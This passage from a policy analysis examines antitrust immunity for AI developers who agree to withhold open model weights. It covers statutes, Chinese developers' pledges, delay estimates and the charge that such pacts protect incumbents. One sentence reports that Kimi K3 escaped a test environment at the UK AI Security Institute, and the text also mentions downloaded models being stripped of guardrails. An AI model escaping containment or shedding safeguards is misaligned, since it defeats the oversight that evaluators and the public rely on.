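Current and former antitrust officials mostly doubt that AI developers need immunity. Woodward suggested that existing law can accommodate coordination on safety. Jonathan Kanter, head of the Antitrust Division under President Biden, argued that companies "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products, and that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, also under Biden, said that existing laws were enough to deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Ferguson was openly suspicious of the proposed exemptions.

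Their confidence is reasonable for much of what the companies want to do, because sharing a jailbreak or a threat report need not restrict anyone's sales. But none of these statements addresses a promise to withhold weights, and according to Mondaq's analysis, coordinating release dates or output carries more risk than sharing threat information. Kanter's first argument also assumes that a company can make its own product safe by itself. That is true of a hosted model, but a closed developer cannot protect the public from a rival's published weights.

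In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal one but wanted guidance or prompt business review letters. One argued that *Professional Engineers* may prevent agencies from weighing safety against competition. If so, guidance could not make an agreement lawful, and the developers would need a statute. Another noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

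In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a lawyer's commentary, Miller argues that companies have more legal room to work together on safety than the debate over antitrust waivers implies. He is probably right about testing and warnings. The companies' demand for immunity seems well founded only for agreements that impose a mutual ban with penalties.

### Immunity in return for open weights

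The Manhattan Institute proposes giving AI laboratories antitrust immunity if they release independently vetted open-weight models on a schedule. The immunity would let them cooperate on safety and on preventing theft and distillation of their models.

The institute wants more American models in a market where Chinese ones lead. On Hugging Face, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads in the year to February 2026 and American ones for 36.5%. The institute blames this partly on American models being released only occasionally, so software developers can't plan around them. With regular releases, many hosts could offer the same American model and compete on price.

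A withholding pact and this trade have opposing aims, but they could coexist if both used the same capability threshold, with members withholding models above it and publishing models below it. The institute concedes that few models may be suitable, since each must be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, be safe enough to publish, and not threaten the company's intellectual property.

The range can also disappear. Under the earlier test with an absolute line at 70, if the best Chinese open-weight model scores 60, an American laboratory could publish a model scoring 65. If the Chinese model improves to 72, any American model that beats it is also over the line. The laboratory would then have to publish a weak model that few people want, or lose its immunity. It would also have a strong motive to argue that its model had passed.

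A developer that must release a model's weights by June has less reason to spend another three months retraining the model as an attacker would. The release schedule would therefore need to let the evaluator postpone a release without ending the developer's antitrust immunity.

### A legal mandate

A statute that forbade publishing weights above a threshold would remove the antitrust problem, because developers that obey a law have not conspired. Developers would not have to give notice or prove that their motives were pure. The statute would also bind developers that would never have signed an agreement, which immunity cannot do. Competitors could jointly ask Congress for such a rule even though they could not safely adopt it by contract.

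*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) outlines a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress in the autumn. Developers would test models for serious risks and publish safety plans, and registered outside evaluators would review them regularly. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could block a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

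This procedure suits hosted models better than published weights. Suppose an evaluator discovers the danger on Monday and reports it on Thursday, and the judge rules a week later. The developer can still take a hosted model offline, but if it published the weights on Tuesday, the order comes too late. For open-weight releases, the law would need a waiting period that begins before publication.

The framework behind the draft, which Anthropic published in June, would also leave out some open-weight developers. Training a very large model is not enough to bring a developer under it. The developer must also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A start-up below both figures could publish a dangerous model without falling under the rules.

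A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about their frontier models before deployment, according to *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece in Reason. The piece objects that the department could nationalise a technology it considered too dangerous. Publishing weights is irreversible, so review should come first, but the bill would ensure this only if "deployment" includes publishing weights. The term is similarly ambiguous in the Seoul commitments.

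A mandate protects companies only while they do what it requires, so developers would still need immunity if they agreed among themselves to go further, for instance by withholding models that the law allowed them to publish. Private agreements can also be quicker than legislation. The agencies issued their guidance on sharing cyber threats in April 2014, and Congress took another 20 months to pass the exemption. A sensible order might be a supervised agreement under section 708 first and a statute later.

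### What immunity cannot do

Immunity makes an agreement lawful, but it does not make anyone join or comply. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a developer that publishes alone gets 25 instead of 10 whether or not the agreement is legal. Immunity helps only indirectly, by letting members add a bond or a fine to the agreement without increasing their antitrust risk.

Congress also cannot exempt conduct from foreign competition law. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988, the European Court of Justice considered producers outside the European Community that had coordinated the prices they charged customers inside it. Some American producers belonged to an export association that an American statute exempted from antitrust law. The Court held that Europe could still apply its own rules because the statute permitted such associations but did not require them. It annulled the European Commission's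 decision against the association on other grounds.

American antitrust immunity would not protect a withholding pact from European competition law. The developers would still be free under American law to publish their weights, so they could not claim that it forced them to restrict supply in Europe. They would have to satisfy the four conditions for exemption under Article 101(3). An American law requiring them to withhold the weights would give them a stronger defense, since they would have had no choice.

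Companies can sometimes avoid foreign competition law by limiting an agreement to their home market. AI developers could not, because weights published in one country can be downloaded in others. An agreement that let members publish in Europe would not keep the weights from users elsewhere, and a worldwide agreement would need every major competition authority to tolerate it.

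## Chinese and open-weight developers outside the agreements

Immunity would protect the companies that join a withholding agreement. But most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, few of which have signed anything alongside American developers.

### What the main publishers have signed

The table covers eleven developers that publish open-weight models. Xiaomi is a Chinese phone maker, and Ai2 is an American non-profit institute that publishes its training data as well as its weights. The last column refers to a Chinese pledge from December 2024.

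| Developer | Seoul commitments | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord | Own safety framework | China's AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | Yes, December 2026 | Yes |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | None on METR's lists | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | No | No | No | None on METR's lists | Not among the first signatories |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | Yes | No | No | Joint document with Concordia AI | Yes |
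| MiniMax | Yes, February 2025 | No | No | None on METR's lists | Yes |
| Xiaomi | No | No | No | None on METR's lists | Not among the first signatories |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No | Not in full | Not a Chinese company |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not a Chinese company |
| Nvidia | Yes, February 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Not a Chinese company |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not a Chinese company |
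| Ai2 | No | No | No | None on METR's lists | Not a Chinese company |

Six of the eleven developers signed the Seoul commitments, but only Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House accord, and only Meta and OpenAI also belong to the Forum. Moonshot, Xiaomi and Ai2 have joined none of the agreements in the table. Ai2's absence probably matters least, because its models are further from any likely capability threshold. Moonshot's absence matters a great deal, because its Kimi K3 set off the largest dispute about open weights in 2026.

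DeepSeek's framework is the newest. According to Inc. Russia, if DeepSeek cannot show a sufficient safety margin for a model in the framework's highest tier, it may delay the release, publish a different version or limit particular abilities. Publishing a different version could resemble what Meta did with Muse Spark Open.

### China's AI Safety Commitments

On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments launched by the AI Industry Alliance. The alliance works closely with a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

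The 17 signatories are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business), Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Ant, 360, SenseTime, China Telecom's AI company and China Mobile. The translation in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) calls DeepSeek "DeepQuest" and gives MiniMax its registered name, Shanghai Xiyu, so an English reader could easily miss them.

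The companies make six promises:

1. Set up a safety team and manage risk throughout a model's development and use.
2. Have specialists attack each model in tests before its release or update.
3. Protect training data and users' data.
4. Secure the hardware and software that the models run on.
5. Tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries.
6. Research the safety of new uses, such as AI agents and robots.

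Open release appears once, under the first promise, where companies undertake to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". A July 2025 successor text, the China AI Safety and Development Association's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), keeps this clause. Its Chinese wording translates more literally as a commitment to take corresponding safety measures when open-sourcing. The clause therefore presupposes that companies will release models openly. It specifies no measures and no circumstances in which a company should withhold a model.

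The first promise also commits companies to setting "realistic safety risk baselines". The 2025 Chinese text is closer to "baselines that fit actual needs", and each company sets its own.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that this pledge shares so much language with the Seoul commitments that he thinks Seoul directly inspired it. A withholding agreement needs both red lines and terms on open weights, but the Chinese text has a line on open source and no red lines, while the Seoul text has red lines and never mentions open-weight models. Singer suggests that the Chinese government did not want to appear to be overregulating AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

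The Chinese pledge carries no penalties, but the think tank asked signatories for details of their safety teams and testing data by 15 March 2025 and pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as references. Singer notes that the alliance's working groups issued recommendations and a pledge in 2019 and 2020 that later formed the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If China regulates open release by law, it may draw on the newer pledge's clause on open source.

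So far, the pledge has produced little that outsiders can check. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for about 31 (3.6%) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Some of the 857 models came out before the pledge. A company may also test a model without publishing the results, but competitors in a pact would need to see them.

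### Kimi K3 and the letter of July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and claimed world-class performance on several benchmarks, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States* (2026). Anyone could download the model. Within days, news reports said the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials would examine the models for theft of intellectual property and might sanction the companies behind them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026).

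On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and several investors. The letter does not mention China or Moonshot. It asks American policymakers to:

- give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power;
- invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods;
- avoid "premature restrictions on open models" that would reduce competition or push innovation abroad;
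- treat distillation as a normal technique, and deal with unlawful copying through targeted legal and commercial rules.

Nvidia and the other signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, and that a few closed models would create single points of failure. To address the risks, they propose "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms".

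That last phrase is the hardest to reconcile with a withholding agreement, which has to take effect before anyone is harmed. The word "premature" is easier to reconcile, since a signatory could say that restricting a model was no longer premature once it had failed a hostile fine-tuning test. The letter opposes government restrictions and does not commit anyone to publish a particular model, so signing it would not strictly prevent a company from joining a pact.

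This may explain how OpenAI and Google could sign over the following weekend while keeping their flagship models' weights private. Nvidia's letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Amazon, SpaceX and Cohere. On 27 July, according to Axios, Nvidia also launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose founding members wanted regulators to support open models as defensive tools. Anthropic did not sign the letter, and Amodei disputed its security argument, though he too opposed a ban.

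Commercial interests explain much of this. Tom's Hardware noted that all the model developers among the first 25 signatories already published weights. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that companies that build products on other companies' models, such as Replit, want cheap ones. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, said Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have feared that the government would decide which models companies could sell. In June, the administration had effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market.

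The letter received over 270 signatures in ten days, which shows that AI companies can act together in public very quickly. But signing required almost no sacrifice, and nearly all of the companies stood to gain if the letter's requests were met. A withholding pact would need far fewer signatures, but each would have to come from a company that would give something up.

None of the six Chinese developers in the table signed the letter, which is unsurprising because it was about American leadership. The dispute still affected them, since Washington had considered banning their products and American companies had opposed the ban mostly for their own reasons.

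### Why Chinese developers stay out

Competition within China strengthens the commercial reasons described earlier for open-weight developers in general. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that allows commercial use and modification, so companies could run it on their own servers and cloud providers could sell access to it. Inc. Russia points out that if DeepSeek kept its best models closed, customers with confidential data could turn to open models from Alibaba, Moonshot and others. A promise from OpenAI would not prevent this, so DeepSeek would first need promises from its Chinese rivals.

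American-led bodies also give Chinese developers few ways to join. Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists six members, all American, and the directors named in the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) come from the same six. To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, has a documented safety record and intends to contribute. None of these conditions mentions nationality. DeepSeek or Alibaba could probably meet the first, but the safety condition would be harder because they publish so few test results.

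A Chinese company would also be joining a group that is partly organised against it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors' attempts to distil their models. Meserole's June testimony that members had not discussed how to counter distillation suggests this cooperation stopped at detection, but DeepSeek would still be unlikely to give its unreleased test results to a body that was watching for its accounts.

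According to Singer, the organisers of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, so exclusion is only part of the explanation. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI eventually signed the commitments, while DeepSeek and Alibaba signed only the Chinese pledge. Singer says Chinese policymakers often launch a domestic version of an idea before joining an international one, because ideas with Chinese roots are easier to defend at home.

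American companies that keep their model weights closed wrote many of the proposals that a Chinese developer would now have to accept. Amodei's September 2026 plan calls for companies in democratic countries to agree before any deal with authoritarian governments, so DeepSeek would be asked to accept limits that its closed competitors had already set.

Smaller American laboratories have a similar complaint about Washington. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that critics feared the government was quietly deciding who got a head start.

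The White House accord fits this explanation less well. According to reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg, whose company publishes weights, pitched the accord at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did not sign, as the Hindustan Times also reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. But the accord is still an agreement among American companies and their president.

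### What Chinese officials have said

News searches up to early December found no official Chinese reply to the pacing proposals of September 2026. The official Chinese statements closest in date concern distillation, and they show how Beijing was describing American AI policy at the time.

On 27 July, after American officials had threatened sanctions, China's Commerce Ministry urged Washington to stop smearing Chinese AI companies. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called the threats a typical form of "AI hegemony". In a translation by the Chinese politics newsletter Sinocism (2026), the spokesperson objected to Washington "politicizing and weaponizing science, technology, economic and trade issues". CSET notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that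 the practice was widespread in both countries.

On 8 September, three American security agencies issued an advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The ministry responded the next day, three days before Amodei's essay. It called distillation a normal technical and commercial matter and the advisory further proof of an American "pursuit of technological hegemony and computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning attributed China's progress to its own efforts, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

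An official who reads American AI policy this way would probably see a capability threshold written by American companies as another restriction on Chinese competitors. That is an inference, and Chinese officials have also spoken in favour of restraint. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called unchecked global competition in AI a "gray rhino", a probable danger that people neglect. He compared safety to the brakes on a car, without which a driver cannot accelerate with confidence, and he wanted the United Nations to play the central role. In June 2026, Mao said that AI should not become a field of confrontation among major powers (Zhao, 2026, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*).

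Chinese academics have also followed the idea of a pause. A summary from Fudan University, written before September, reports the argument that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making anyone safer. It describes a proposed pause that would require frontier laboratories in several countries to stop at the same time, under effective verification. The summary does not endorse this reasoning.

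### Beijing's own restrictions

The Chinese government supports open release, but with conditions. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must" encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", then went on to call for "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading the first statement without the second. Webster concluded in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness with control.

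On 16 October, China's Commerce Ministry published a draft that would restrict or ban the export of 40 technologies, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). The draft would ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and might restrict the overseas use of models that officials judge to be "world-leading". It was not yet in force when Infobae reported on it in mid-November. The Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) took the draft as a signal that Beijing could shut off the supply of open models, though it was not doing so yet.

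Alibaba's decision to keep its latest flagship closed came at about the same time, and other developers also became more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro and that Tencent did much the same with Hy4 before releasing it in early November.

Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that month that models' cyber abilities "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm", and that biology would soon follow. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike had recently said that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and Kimi K3 had also recently escaped from a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute.

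There is no public sign that the companies agreed on any of this, and each had its own reason to act. Alibaba may want to sell its best model, and a government proposal that affects them all is enough to explain the rest. A Chinese rule is the most promising route to Chinese participation in a withholding pact, because it would bind Moonshot and Xiaomi, which have signed nothing, without any agreement among competitors.

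An export rule would be a poor substitute for a safety threshold, though. It would rest on China's strategic interests, so officials could grant licences to favoured countries or keep a harmless model at home because it was valuable. It might also allow publication inside China, and anyone there could copy the weights abroad. Removing cyber functions has limits too, since their overlap with defensive skills might let a downloader restore some of them.

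### What a pact of the willing could buy

Suppose that only the American developers and Mistral joined, and Chinese developers kept publishing. How much later would dangerous weights become public?

How much the agreements can achieve while other developers release weights depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that they trailed by about three months on average on its index of general capability. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. These estimates measure different things, and companies that remove cyber abilities from their open models might widen the second gap without changing the first.

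The public already has this delay without any pact. A pact adds to it only if a member would otherwise have published first. Count the months from the day a closed model first passes the capability threshold. If the first member would publish equally capable weights after *M* months, and the first outsider after *X* months, then

delay gained = X − M, or zero if the outsider is first

| Illustrative case | *M* | *X* | Delay gained |
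|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders lead, as Chinese developers mostly do now | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| A member is slightly ahead | 5 | 7 | 2 months |
| A closed developer would publish its flagship at once | 0 | 7 | 7 months |

As long as outsiders release the most capable open-weight models, the pact can delay the open release of a capability by at most the time those models lag behind the frontier, which the institute puts at four to seven months on cyber tasks. It would gain that much only by stopping a company from publishing a frontier model's weights on the day the model was finished, which no closed developer does now. If, without the pact, there were a 10% chance of such a release each time a model passed the threshold, and the lag were 5.5 months, the pact would gain about 17 days on average.

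A pact gains more by recruiting outsiders. Suppose six developers each have the same small, independent chance every month of publishing an open-weight model above the threshold. If the first release comes after 5.5 months on average, the middle of the institute's range, a single developer would take six times as long, or 33 months. With *n* developers still free to publish, the average wait is 33 / *n* months.

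| Developers that sign | Developers still publishing | Average wait | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5.5 months | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 6.6 months | 1.1 months |
| 2 | 4 | 8.3 months | 2.8 months |
| 3 | 3 | 11 months | 5.5 months |
| 4 | 2 | 16.5 months | 11 months |
| 5 | 1 | 33 months | 27.5 months |

Each additional signatory lengthens the wait for an open-weight release above the threshold by more than the one before. The first two together add less than three months, while the fifth alone adds more than sixteen. If half of the capable publishers sign, the wait doubles, which could help defenders who know what to prepare for.

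The larger figures are too optimistic. Developers learn from the same closed models and published research, so if one is able to publish, the others are probably close behind. The last one still publishing would also attract all the customers the others had turned away, and their money would help it move faster. The model's assumption that all developers move at the same speed also makes a pact among willing developers look more effective than it would be, since most of the fastest open-weight developers are Chinese.

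Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI already restrict some releases in their own ways. If all three withheld every model above the threshold without a joint agreement, the wait in this example would double to 11 months. The wait would end as soon as one of the remaining three developers published such a model.

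## The charge that withholding protects incumbents

Openly released model weights give customers a cheap alternative to what OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Critics therefore suspect that calls for restraint protect closed developers' prices as much as public safety. No pact on withholding weights exists, so most of these critics have attacked regulation or a joint slowdown, but their argument applies better to such a pact.

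### How a pact could raise prices

The argument has five steps:

1. When a developer publishes weights, any cloud company can run the model and sell access to it. The hosts all sell the same product, so they compete on price, and the price falls towards the cost of the computing.
2. This limits what a closed developer can charge. Customers will pay the price of the best open model plus whatever the closed model's better quality is worth to them.
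3. A pact stops open models at the threshold while closed models keep improving. The gap in quality grows, and the price that closed developers can charge grows with it.
4. Closed developers give up almost nothing in return, because they were never going to publish their flagships.
5. If the threshold stays fixed, models that were exceptional when the parties signed become ordinary. A restriction on a few dangerous models ends up covering most of the models that businesses want.

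As an illustration, suppose hosts sell the best open model for $1 per million tokens, about what it costs them to run, and this model has just reached the threshold. A closed model is four months ahead, and customers will pay $2 more per million tokens for every four months of lead.

| Time after open models stop at the threshold | Closed developers' lead | Most they can charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 4 months | $3 |
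| 6 months | 10 months | $6 |
| 12 months | 16 months | $9 |

Prices would probably stay well below these ceilings, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also compete with one another. As with the antitrust risk described earlier, a pact raises prices only to the extent that it works, so higher prices would not prove that its members had acted in bad faith.

### Raising rivals' costs and regulatory capture

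Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) explains how a company can profit by making its competitors' business more expensive. Even if the competitors stay in business, their higher prices let the company raise its own. A rule that raises the company's costs can still be profitable if it raises rivals' costs more. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), for example, a small American coal company alleged that large mines had agreed with the miners' union to impose high wages on the whole industry. The large mines used more machinery, so wages made up less of their costs.

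Safety audits could work the same way. An audit costing $5 million a year would take a quarter of the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million, but less than 0.01% of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $65 billion a year in August, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026).

A pact to withhold weights is a clearer case of protecting incumbents than an audit requirement, because a closed developer pays almost nothing to comply and nearly all of any price rise is profit. The pact also raises costs for companies that don't develop models. A start-up that builds its product on a downloaded model never signed the pact, but it has to pay for a hosted model if the next version of its free one is withheld. Exempting small developers doesn't help the start-up, because it isn't a developer.

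Regulatory capture is a related idea, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this usually happens, because a few companies each have a great deal at stake while each customer loses too little to fight back. The Townhall opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major long-distance airline (a "trunk carrier").

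That example is weaker evidence against safety rules than the column implies. The Board controlled routes and fares, and from 1958 a different federal agency set the safety rules. After Congress voted in 1978 to phase out the Board's controls, new airlines entered the market and still had to meet safety standards. Rules that limit competition can therefore be separate from rules that prevent accidents. A pact on weights is harder to judge because a single clause would do both.

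### What is known about prices

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, provides the best available evidence on prices. Nagle and Yue studied usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, and found that open models cost about 87% less to use than closed ones and reached around 90% of closed models' performance at release. Closed models still handled about 80% of usage. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers could save roughly $25 billion a year by switching wherever an open model was the better buy. Nagle has worked as an economist for the Linux Foundation, which signed the July 2026 letter defending open weights.

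These figures support the first step of the argument, that competition among hosts keeps open models cheap. They support the second step less well, because if most customers pay several times more for a closed model when a nearly equal open one is available, the open model is not restraining closed prices very much. The data are from 2025, however. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes how Kimi K3 rattled Silicon Valley in July 2026 by approaching American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, which suggests pressure on closed prices has grown since.

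The charge rests on sound theory and a measured price gap, but nobody seems to have published an independent estimate of how much closed developers would raise their prices if the strongest open models disappeared.

### Sacks, Ferguson and other critics

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's AI adviser and now co-chairs his council on science and technology. He has made the charge more often than anyone:

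- In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).
- In July 2026, during the dispute over Chinese models, he wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", as PPC Land reported.
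- In August he attacked the idea of a FINRA for AI. He called the "self" in self-regulatory a "total fig leaf", because the body would report to the government and approve models before release. He predicted long queues at a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences.
- On 13 September he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down by themselves, and to stop pretending that Washington had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post.
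- After Amodei's essay of 30 November he objected to "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", in a reply quoted by Ya Libnan. He added that such rules do not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

Sacks's advice to go ahead alone makes sense for a slowdown, because Anthropic and OpenAI can train more slowly whenever they like. It would change nothing about weights, which they already withhold. He would rely on product liability instead, even though it is hard to trace an attack to downloaded weights.

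One point in his September post does apply to weights. He objected to evaluators policing competitors who "aren't even at the frontier", and a weights pact would also police such competitors, since the best open models trail the closed ones by months. But open models four months behind a dangerous model will soon match its abilities, and Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that users can download and strip of their guardrails.

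In August, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson sounded unconcerned about model developers, calling competition among them "pretty ferocious" and saying the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He was much harsher on 15 September, three days after Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in Washington, according to Mondaq. He said companies that asked for both wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* adds that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

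Ferguson was objecting to the combination of an antitrust exemption, which lets the leading firms agree on a rule, and regulation, which then imposes that rule on everyone else. A weights pact that began with antitrust immunity and later became a statute, the order suggested earlier for legal cover, would closely fit his description. That is a reason to scrutinise the terms before Congress copies them into law.

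The charge also comes from competitors and from critics who want more regulation. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" could not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Cohere later signed the Paris call alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, so Gomez apparently has no objection to joint promises when governments take part. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the exemption request "a ruse". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make the risks worse, but doubts that the company currently winning the race should police it.

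Others accept that the fears are sincere. Gold, who wanted a law forcing companies to publish weights, told Amodei he believed him. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe, an anti-monopoly group, says many of the safety views are "very genuinely held", but points out that the companies "don't have huge moats".

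Evidence of lobbying for a ban is thin. According to PPC Land, one source told Axios in July that leading laboratories or their allies approached the administration every three to five months to propose banning open-source models. If true, this would support Sacks, but the source is anonymous and the account names no laboratory.

AI Central, an opinion newsletter, extends the charge to the White House accord, arguing that the six signatories already had the controls they promised and that a line about possibly writing these measures into law would let them impose the same costs on smaller rivals later. But Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights, signed the accord, and Zuckerberg reportedly drafted it. It can therefore hardly be a plan by closed developers to suppress open ones, though it may still favour big companies over small ones.

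### What Anthropic says about open weights

Amodei answered the charge on 27 July 2026, writing that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" whose users pay only for the computing needed to run them. He conceded that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition. He opposed such a ban because it would not stop the people likely to misuse the models, who are not legitimate American businesses.

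He proposed three other measures: keeping powerful chips from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He argued that the tests should be used to find out whether open models are riskier, and he mentioned training methods that might make open models safer.

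This position is reasonable and much narrower than a ban. But two of its three measures, restricting chips and distillation, would make it harder for Chinese developers to build the cheap models that put pressure on Anthropic's prices. Amodei has a separate reason for both, his fear of military AI in authoritarian hands, so they don't show that he is seeking protection. A critic looking only at effects would still find that they weaken Anthropic's strongest low-cost rivals.

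The same test can also pass a hosted model and fail an equally capable open-weight one, because an open-weight developer can count only the safeguards that survive retraining. That result may be right, since the open model does pose more risk, but a neutral rule could still keep many open models off the market.

Amodei disputed the July letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears, a capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a virus with widely available materials, while a defence takes years. If he is right, withholding such a model is justified however much Anthropic earns from it. He wants pre-release tests to answer such questions, but testing a model can measure only how much it helps attackers, not how quickly a country can make and distribute a vaccine.

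The economist Bruce Yandle described this kind of alliance in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because legal shops were closed. The bootleggers' profits did not make the Baptists wrong, though they made the laws easier to pass and perhaps harder to repeal.

Kahn makes a similar point about restaurants. Big chains cope more easily with food safety rules than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison supports audits better than withholding, because health inspectors check how a restaurant cooks but do not ban takeaway food, which would be the equivalent of withholding weights.

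Anthropic also has an answer to the complaint about fixed costs. Amodei said in August that the company tried "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. The Townhall column argues that Anthropic prefers audits to product liability, which would cost it more, and cites the absence of liability from Amodei's September essay. One omission is weak evidence, and Anthropic (2026) had proposed in June that complying with a federal safety law should give a developer no immunity from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei repeating this in November, when he said that "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability."

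None of this can show what Anthropic's motives are, and Amodei has made its commercial and safety motives harder to separate. In his November essay he argues that careful companies pull the rest of the industry towards better practice, and do so more effectively when they are in the lead. By that reasoning, whatever helps Anthropic commercially also helps safety.

### Signs that separate safety from protection

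The terms of a pact are easier to check than the motives behind it. Five of them should differ depending on whether the members want safety or protection:

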